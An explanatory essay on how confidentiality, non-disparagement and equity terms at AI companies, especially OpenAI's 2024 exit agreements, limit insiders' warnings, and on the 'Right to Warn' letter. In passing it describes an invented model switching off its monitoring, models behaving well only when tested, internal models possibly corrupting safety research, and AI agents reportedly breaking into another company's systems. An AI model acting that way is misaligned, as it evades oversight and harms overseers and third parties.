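# Speech restrictions on AI company employees and whether evidence of AI danger reaches the public

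## How employers limit what staff may say, and why insiders' evidence matters

AI companies, like most technology employers, have their staff sign contracts that limit what they may tell outsiders. The contracts protect software designs, customers' data and business plans, and even the companies' critics mostly accept that these deserve protection. But some of the people who build the most capable AI systems think those systems could do grave harm, and much of the evidence on that question appears first inside the companies. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor who has seen such a company's systems or decisions from within, may have a finding that scientists, lawmakers and the public would want to examine, but may also have signed a promise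 not to share it.

### The contracts and the money behind them

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise not to reveal the employer's non-public information. The wording usually covers much more than trade secrets such as source code or the recipe for training a model. OpenAI's exit papers (2024), for instance, listed "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies" as proprietary information. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, signed the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His later commentary, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy the system, from confidential information, which can mean anything non-public. He imagines a company whose employees openly tell each other that they don't care whether their AI makes fair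 decisions. An employee who repeated that outside the company would break the agreement, even though the information wouldn't help a competitor.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer, even when the criticism is true and uses only public information. It restricts much more speech than defamation law, which covers only false statements of fact. Employment lawyers at Mintz (2025) say they draft these clauses to cover opinions as well as facts, so saying "in my opinion, so-and-so is a bad manager" can be a breach. Truth is often no defence. National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* describes a case in which the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld a judgment against former employees who had told others, accurately, that the authorities were investigating their old employer for insurance fraud.

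An employee who signs a release of claims, usually on leaving, gives up the right to sue over what has happened so far, which can include a demotion or dismissal that she regards as punishment for raising a concern. The release does not itself stop her from speaking. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, sets out some limits on releases of discrimination claims in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. A release cannot cover future events, and the employer must give "consideration" for it, meaning something of value to which the employee is not already entitled. Pay that she has already earned may not meet this condition. By giving up the right to sue, an employee loses a possible route to evidence as well as compensation, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over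 its documents.

Equity makes these promises harder to break. Technology companies give their staff much of their pay in shares or similar units, which the employee earns, or "vests", over several years. Employees lose their unvested equity when they leave, so they have a financial reason to keep their jobs. Some contracts also allow a clawback, in which the company cancels or takes back even vested equity.

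Tender offers give an employer a less visible kind of leverage. They are organised sales in which holders of a private company's equity can turn it into cash, and Fortune (2024) says they have become more important to technology workers as fewer companies list on public markets. If the company decides who may take part, it can leave a former employee with valuable shares but no way to sell them. SpaceX held such sales about twice a year, and according to HR Grapevine (2024) it excluded people whom it judged to have committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or to have broken its written policies. This leverage matters much less at SpaceX now, because shareholders in a listed company can generally sell without the company's help, and SpaceX was preparing to list its shares by June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Reserves Up to 5% of IPO Stock for Staff and Friends* (2026) reported.

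### One employee, five posts

Lena, an invented safety tester at an invented company, has signed both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause. Last month, in 14 of 200 trials, she watched an unreleased model switch off the software that monitors it. Here are some things she might post online.

| What Lena writes | Breaks confidentiality? | Breaks non-disparagement? |
|---|---|---|
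| "Our next model switched off its own monitoring in 14 of 200 trials." | Yes | Probably |
| "Our next model is the best programmer I have ever worked with." | Yes | No |
| "The company's website promises outside testing before every release. Its last release had none. That is reckless." | No | Yes |
| "I would not trust our chief executive with this technology." | No | Yes |
| "Models sometimes behave well only because they detect a test. Governments should require outside testing." | No | No |

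This classification is based on the wording of the promises. A court might refuse to enforce one of them, and the law protects some reports to government agencies regardless of the contract. Some statements are also hard to classify. "I resigned over something I saw in testing" doesn't disclose a result, but it reveals that a worrying one exists, and lawyers could argue at length over whether it is allowed.

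A scientist would most want the trial count from Lena, but her confidentiality agreement bars her from publishing it. That would remain true if her employer dropped the non-disparagement clause, though she could then call the company reckless and point people to its website.

### What insiders see and outsiders do not

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, concludes that AI companies hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a model once it is released. Thousands of them are willing to probe for dangerous behaviour, and the report counts that breadth as an advantage over any company's own testers. To measure the gap between what companies and outsiders know, the report uses the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored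 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models in use.

Those scores are two years old and based on what developers submitted. California has since passed SB 53, which requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about that use they must disclose.

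Outsiders have the least insight into how AI companies use their models internally. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), frontier companies use models internally before releasing them, sometimes long before. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used this way. Such models write code, generate training data and help with safety research. Charnock and colleagues worry that if such a model pursued aims its developers never intended, it could skew the safety research or corrupt its successor's training data. Only employees who review the model's work would have a chance to notice.

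The gap between what insiders and the public know may well grow. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees thought commercial pressure, leaks and boasting would work against keeping the models internal.

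Developers also know which safety problems came up during development and how a model did on the company's own tests, but much of this stays undisclosed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Charnock and colleagues list what companies ought to reveal, which gives a fair idea of what an insider can know. The list includes what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how long models run with nobody steering them, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors consistently and succeeded. Companies volunteer some of this information. For example, Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a large jump in its hacking ability.

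Near-misses are harder still to learn about, because they cause no harm. An engineer might spot a harmful change that a model has made to some code, reverse it, and not report it. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting safety incidents in American aviation, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as one precedent for a reporting system in AI.

Outsiders can't tell from a model itself whether managers released it over the objections of their safety staff. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, and note that this may violate no existing law. A regulator may then have no reason to investigate, and the most likely source of evidence is the people who were present when the decision was made. This fits *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), in which the whistleblower worked for the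 organisation at fault in at least 90% of cases. That figure covers only people who spoke, so it doesn't show how many others saw something and kept quiet.

Companies have withheld knowledge of a danger before. Bommasani and colleagues recount how tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the firms paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Neither case is evidence that AI companies are hiding anything comparable. But insiders matter more in AI than they did for cigarettes. Scientists outside the tobacco industry established the link with lung cancer in the 1950s from their own studies, whereas scientists outside an AI company cannot test a model it has not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates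 that building a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### From private observation to accepted knowledge

Before something like Lena's trial count becomes accepted knowledge, someone has to notice it, someone has to disclose it, others have to check it, and experts and the public have to accept it. Speech restrictions mainly affect disclosure and, less obviously, checking.

Speech restrictions hardly affect what employees notice, and they didn't stop Lena from noticing. However, companies do restrict who may use their unreleased models, and an employee without access has nothing to report about how they behave.

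An employee who discloses inside information can breach her contracts and risk losing her equity. Some people take such risks. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes Christopher Wylie as one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for violating his NDAs. Wylie revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, and several federal inquiries followed.

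Suppose Lena posts her number anyway. To check it, an outside scientist would need the model, the logs and the test set-up, and the company has all of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that developers have withheld or limited access to such information. Colleagues who watched the same trials could confirm the count, but they have signed the same agreement. Even when a company invites reviewers in, staff may hold back for fear of breaching their contracts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raises this problem and offers a simple remedy, which is for managers to tell staff exactly what they may share. Released models are easier to examine, but Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often prohibit outside safety research, so a researcher who finds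 a flaw risks a ban.

Outside checks can work when the company cooperates. Anthropic let David Rein of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems, and he found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Contracts have the least influence over whether people accept a warning, since no clause can determine what a reader believes. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after three years. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts about the dangers of the technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling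 with our lives* (2026). Agreement between a departing employee and a current one carries weight as testimony, but it is not a result that an outside laboratory can replicate.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that employees need a right to warn because broad confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation keep their evidence from the public. Defenders of confidentiality say that it protects trade secrets and security, and that employees should take concerns to internal channels, regulators and trusted outside assessors. Others say that insiders already speak publicly and often, and that the real obstacle is that their audience does not believe them.

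## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a release of claims. The release it then sent them also included promises never to disparage OpenAI or reveal the agreement's terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in two reports for the news site Vox, and within a week OpenAI had apologised and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. Several of the documents have since become public and show how the threat worked.

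### The papers a departing employee received

OpenAI's staff held their equity as "units" in a holding company, Aestas, rather than as ordinary shares. The units were a large part of their pay. Business Insider reported a base salary of $300,000 and a yearly grant of about $500,000 in units.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the rules for these units. A quarter of a grant vested on its first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. A departing employee could lose even her vested units, which technology workers tend to assume are theirs for good. She had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If she didn't, all her units would fall to zero, effective the day she left, and she would have to repay anything she had received on them since.

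This rule required a release of claims and did not mention criticism. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide what else went into it. Even an employee who had read the agreement closely before joining might have expected only a routine promise not to sue.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Made vested units depend on a release within 60 days; gave the company control over sales |
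| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, as general counsel | Told the employee that she had to sign a release to keep her vested units |
| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Added the promises of silence |

Employees who signed OpenAI's General Release agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party. The promise covered the company and its officers, directors, employees and equity holders, so as worded it also barred a former researcher from disparaging Altman or an OpenAI investor. It applied to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A lawyer might argue that a sincere safety warning has a different purpose, but someone with most of her savings at stake would hardly want to test that argument.

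She also had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them told anyone else. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it.

Her equity was still at risk after she signed. If OpenAI later proved that she had broken the agreement, it could recover its legal fees and everything she had received under the agreement, including the units. Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees. A former employee who challenged the terms as unlawful would therefore have risked a large legal bill.

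In return, she could keep the units she had already earned. The release lists no other payment, so a court might have found that OpenAI gave her no valid consideration. OpenAI could have answered that the units had always been conditional, because the grant agreements required a release. Its critics could have replied that nobody had told employees the release would include a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI withdrew the terms before a court ruled on the question.

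The deadlines made legal advice hard to get. The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days, but the General Release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven. One departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, but a company representative insisted on the seven days, according to emails Vox obtained. Another asked for two more weeks and was reminded that not signing "could impact your equity" and assured that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

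### Control over selling

Vox reports that most people gave in and signed. One who refused and hired a lawyer received new papers, which warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" and no longer emphasised cancellation of his equity.

The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI the power to keep former employees from selling their equity. Holders could not transfer units without the company's consent, and the manager, an OpenAI entity for which Altman signed, decided who could take part in each tender offer, how much they could sell and at what price. A former employee excluded from these sales would still own units worth perhaps millions of dollars on paper, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had not taken them away, but she would be unable to sell them, possibly for years.

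The company also had the right to make a former employee sell her units at any time, at its sole discretion, for their fair market value. This matters a great deal when the price is rising quickly, because she misses the later gains. A sale of staff stakes valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024, and another valued it at $500 billion in August 2025. If the company had bought out a critic's $1 million of units at the earlier price, she would have missed a gain of up to $4.8 million. Dilution (new units that shrink each holder's portion) and any cap on her profits would have reduced that figure.

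Another clause let the company cancel the units of people it removed from Aestas on certain grounds, including a good-faith decision that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. Because the clause required one of the listed grounds, it was narrower than Vox's summary, which said it applied to any employee OpenAI dismissed. But "materially adverse" is vague enough that a public critic might reasonably have worried about it.

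### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he believed refusing would cost him his vested units.

TIME puts Kokotajlo's stake at about $2 million, and other press accounts put it at about $1.7 million. In a discussion that the user simeon_c started on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Kokotajlo said that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When a reader asked what he meant, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. If the press figures are right, that would leave the family roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

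He told the forum that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and media attention scared him a little. He also said he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. His refusal therefore left him free to give opinions about OpenAI but gave him no right to publish its internal findings.

Because of the secrecy clause, the forum's readers struggled to understand what had happened to him. One said that he must mean unvested equity, and that companies usually offer extra severance pay in exchange for a signature. That was a reasonable guess about a normal employer, but the reader later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

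### The Vox reports and Altman's denial

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May 2024, days after two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, posted a friendly farewell. Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team with him, at first posted only "I resigned", and people speculated for days about what had gone wrong. That Friday, Leike explained that he thought the company had moved away from a culture focused on safety. Piper wrote that the exit agreement was why so few other former employees were talking.

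After the article came out, OpenAI sent Piper a statement saying it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources said this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on X the next day. He repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called this one of the few times he had been embarrassed while running OpenAI. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

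The documents Vox published on 22 May make that account harder to accept. Altman's signature appears three times on the signature page of the Aestas agreement, which contains both the 60-day rule and the powers over tender offers. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got there without his knowledge. Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress but did not explain.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. The 60-day rule is on page 51 of a dense legal document and refers to a release of claims, not to criticism. He might well have signed it and not known what his staff later put into the General Release. But his statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" misdescribed the contract he had signed, whatever the company did in practice.

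Kwon's position is more awkward because the separation letter with his name on it states the threat plainly. In a message to staff that Vox obtained, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, and took the blame for how long it had lasted. But the representatives who emailed departing employees that spring clearly knew about it, since they were using it to get signatures.

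### Why an unused threat can still work

Nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI cancelled vested units, and the company has consistently denied doing so. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* argues that the company could still have silenced people with the threat alone.

That objection seems right to me on simple incentives alone, whatever anyone's motives. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in vested units and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she criticised the company. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $200,000 and no financial benefit. If the units are most of what her family owns, she may give the possible loss even more weight.

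If a former employee stays quiet, OpenAI has no reason to cancel her vested equity. A record of zero cancellations is therefore consistent with both an empty threat and one that kept everyone quiet.

The secrecy clause made the threat more effective because an employee deciding whether to sign could not easily find out whether former employees had refused, or whether those who refused had kept their units. OpenAI knew it had never cancelled any units, but its representatives were telling people that refusing could affect their equity. Kokotajlo made his decision believing that it could.

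None of this shows how many people withheld something important. Vox reports that most signed but gives no count, and some may have had no wish to criticise OpenAI. A few insiders spoke publicly before the company released anyone. Leike published his concerns on 17 May, and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had also resigned, posted hers on 22 May, calling for better decision-making, accountability and transparency.

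### The release, and what it left in place

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to its former employees, promising that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Under that wording, Kokotajlo would keep the equity he thought he had given up.

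OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the ones they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Observers guessed that this exception covered a handful of senior people who had negotiated their own departures, but OpenAI did not say how many there were.

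The release left confidentiality obligations in place, and it left unclear whether OpenAI might exclude former employees from tender offers. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That answer covers people who join a competitor, but not people who refuse to sign or who criticise the company. In late May a former employee asked OpenAI, in correspondence that he showed to CNBC (2024), whether it would exclude anyone from tender events "under any circumstances" and whether it would ever force former staff to sell. He wrote that he and others could not feel safe from retaliation until they had answers.

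In June 2024, OpenAI changed its rules so that former employees could sell shares on the same terms as current ones (TenderOffer.co, *OpenAI changes secondary stock sale rules, treats ex-staffers equally*, 2024). Fortune reported that about 400 current and former employees were due to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank that December at $210 each. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) also lists former staff among the sellers in an August 2025 deal that was still being negotiated. These reports show that leaving OpenAI did not by itself bar a person from selling, but they do not show whether the company ever turned away a critic.

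### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, when their lawyer wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024, urging him to act. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, shared a copy of the letter.

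The complaint concerned reports to the government, not statements to the public. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, and the whistleblowers argued that OpenAI's contracts did so. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their law firm, lists four alleged violations:

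- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these unlawful terms.
- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The General Release that Vox published supports some of these charges better than others. One paragraph required the chief operating officer's written consent before an employee disclosed proprietary information, with no exception for regulators. But under another paragraph, nothing in the agreement stops an employee from giving information to a state or federal agency's investigation. An employee with seven days and no lawyer might easily have concluded that she couldn't talk to the SEC, though a careful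 lawyer would probably have told her she could. The charge about rewards has firmer support, because the release has the employee waive any money she might recover through an agency's proceedings. OpenAI used several versions of its contracts, so the complaint may also rest on wording from another version.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell all current and former employees that they had a right to report. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask for copies of any revised agreements, the number of employees who had sought permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and details of any SEC investigations.

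No SEC finding or penalty over the agreements has become public. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it investigated and found nothing or never pursued the matter. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Luskin mentions no victory, and as the law firm's press contact when the complaint came out, she had no obvious reason to leave one out. The clearest consequence came in Congress, where Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

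### Other companies, and exit terms in 2026

Anthropic also asked departing staff not to criticise it. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that it had been removing the terms since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's message to its former staff. He said that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. It would continue to honour mutual agreements.

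He also said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, and nobody appears to have shown otherwise. Employees are under much less pressure to sign when only severance is at stake. Someone who turns it down loses extra money, often a few weeks' or months' pay, but keeps everything she has already earned, whereas refusing OpenAI's terms put years of past pay at risk. Anthropic's agreements may still have had a similar effect on public knowledge in one respect, because some of them were themselves secret. The co-founder said certain agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but former employees have reportedly disputed this, saying the ban was explicit.

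Less is known about the exit papers that AI companies use in 2026, and much of the evidence comes from what people say when they leave. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July after eight months. The next morning he wrote that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he still held about $700,000 of OpenAI equity, which he could not sell until the company had listed its shares and a further waiting period had passed. Under the 2023 agreement he would have had no vested units after eight months, so his vesting terms must have been more generous. He was evidently willing to question OpenAI's value in public while it still controlled when he could sell. But his complaint was about money rather than danger, and one person's willingness to speak is weak evidence of what the contracts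 permit.

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September because he left before it vested, not because he refused to sign an agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had worked there for only four months, and that Anthropic's stock starts to vest after six. He kept the equity he had earned earlier at OpenAI. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably collected their stock.

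Until OpenAI goes public, former employees who want to sell their shares will largely depend on sales that the company organises or approves, such as tender offers. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to list its shares, but it has since arranged another tender offer. CTech interprets this as a possible sign that the company is in no hurry to go public.

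## The case for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it. The former OpenAI staff among the signatories could now criticise the company, but they still could not reveal confidential information they had seen there. The signatories asked AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks and, in some circumstances, use confidential information to do so.

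### The people who signed

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Of the six anonymous signatories, four still worked at OpenAI and two had left.

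VentureBeat left Wainwright out of its list of names, and Gazetteer SF described all 13 signatories as former employees. The second mistake matters more because the five who still worked at these companies had the most to lose.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent computer scientists, endorsed the letter without signing it. Research by Bengio and Hinton helped found modern AI.

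The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the signatories' explanations and some replies to them in *OpenAI #8*. Nanda was the only current employee to sign under his own name, and he said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI must earn the public's trust, and because he didn't want the letter to single out OpenAI.

### The argument

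The signatories' case has five premises:

1. AI companies know things that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the various risks are.
2. They have only weak duties to tell governments about this, and none to tell civil society.
3. They have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and unusual corporate structures are not enough to change that.
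4. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
5. Employees can't do this properly, because confidentiality agreements let them take concerns only to the company itself, some fear retaliation, and whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts while many of the feared risks break no law.

They conclude that the companies should promise to let employees speak.

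The remark about corporate structures fits OpenAI, whose nonprofit board controlled the company. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts how the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and most of the board left.

Hilton gave the most persuasive version of the argument. AI companies mainly reassure the public by making voluntary commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities. Hilton thought the framework was well drafted, but managers under commercial pressure might give the testing team too little time, and the public would have no good way of finding out. If only insiders can tell whether a company is keeping its commitments, the public has much more reason to trust those commitments when insiders are free to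 report violations.

Events in 2026 support the premise that AI companies will not disclose everything voluntarily. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but the sequence of events helps his case. Outsiders discovered these incidents because the agents had reached other people's computers. If a similar failure had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, only OpenAI's staff could have reported it.

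Other premises are weaker than they look or have weakened since 2024. SB 53 has strengthened the companies' duty to inform California's government. The lawyer Stephen Kohn disputed the account of whistleblower law. According to Whistleblower Network News, he told a reporter that about 45 states have "public policy" exceptions that can protect a warning about a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law. But he was talking about warnings to the authorities, so even if he is right, an employee who warns the public directly may not be protected.

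### What the four principles would allow

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans risk-related criticism, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than "cancelling", so a company that left a critic's shares intact but shut her out of every tender offer would presumably be breaking its promise. The principle would protect Lena, the invented safety tester, if she published her opinions, but not if she published her test results.

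The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that an employee could check for herself that nobody can identify her. Technology can only partly ensure this. If four people watched Lena's trials, a report about the trials has four possible authors, however secure the channel is.

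Under the third principle, companies would support open criticism and let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected. This exception covers much less than a typical confidentiality agreement. On a generous reading, Lena could post that the model switched off its monitoring in 14 of 200 trials, because that number would hardly help a competitor. But the letter covers confidential information separately, in its fourth principle, which suggests the third mainly protects opinions and general concerns.

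The fourth principle is the controversial one. A company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that employees should reveal no more than necessary and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. If none exists, employees could go straight to the public.

| Lena's situation | Could she publish the trial count? |
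|---|---|
| Her company has no anonymous process. | Yes |
| It has one, but reports go only to its own compliance staff. | Yes, because the process must also reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation |
| It has a full process, which she has not used. | No |
| She used the full process months ago and heard nothing. | Probably |
| The board investigated, disagreed with her and explained why. | Unclear |

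The fourth principle does not repeat the exception for trade secrets, so it is also unclear whether Lena could publish part of the model's design if she thought the public needed it to understand the danger.

### Being informed and being right

Employees' access to information doesn't establish that they judge it well, and people with similar access disagree. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, also cared about the risks of AGI, but he told the signatories that the letter was a serious error. The signatories were also a small, self-selected fraction of OpenAI's staff. Some who didn't sign may have been afraid, and others may have thought the danger was smaller.

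The case for a right to warn is much stronger when an employee reports what she saw than when she predicts what will happen. If managers gave her team four days to do a month's worth of tests, the public may have no way to learn that except from her. But outside scientists may be just as good as she is at predicting whether the company will lose control of its next model.

After the letter, Kokotajlo said on a New York Times podcast that it was "tricky" to give details of OpenAI's failings because he was still bound by confidentiality. He also said that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of AGI, because public information shows them, Gazetteer SF reports. He could be right on both counts, but if outsiders can already see the general danger, the hidden failings are the stronger reason for companies to relax confidentiality.

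Few such failings became public at the time. Platformer found one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the main newspaper report, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it that day, and readers couldn't check who was right. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin. That's plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it, because people with no damning secrets could have written the same letter.

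The first three principles make sense even if employees are wrong, since listeners can judge an opinion for themselves. The fourth relies much more on the employee's judgement. She decides whether the process has failed and how much she needs to reveal, and if she gets it wrong, nobody can make the information secret again.

### What would stop misuse

Achiam's main objection was to the fourth principle. He thought disclosing a frontier company's confidential information could be dangerous even when the employee meant well, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without confidential material.

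He also worried about trust inside the companies. He said staff had long been able to talk publicly about AI catastrophe, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not disclose confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to publish that information, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. This is a serious problem for the signatories, because employees excluded from those meetings would learn less about the risks they might need to warn about.

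Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues had included her in discussions about launches, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome strong objections in a meeting, but it is weaker evidence about whether colleagues would trust someone who might publish what she heard there.

Under the letter's proposal, employees would have to use an adequate process, if their company had one, before going public, so "carte blanche" overstates what the letter asks for. According to thezvi, Saunders and Ziegler explained that the aim was to get companies to create such a process and make sure people used it. On this view, the freedom to go straight to the public mainly penalizes companies that have no proper process, and they can remove the penalty by building one.

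This answers Achiam well where a company has no process for raising concerns. It works less well where a good process exists and an employee rejects its conclusion, because nobody has the job of deciding whether the process failed. The signatories could have given that job to the independent organisation in their second principle. They could also have ruled out publishing details that would help someone cause harm, such as a method for removing a model's safeguards.

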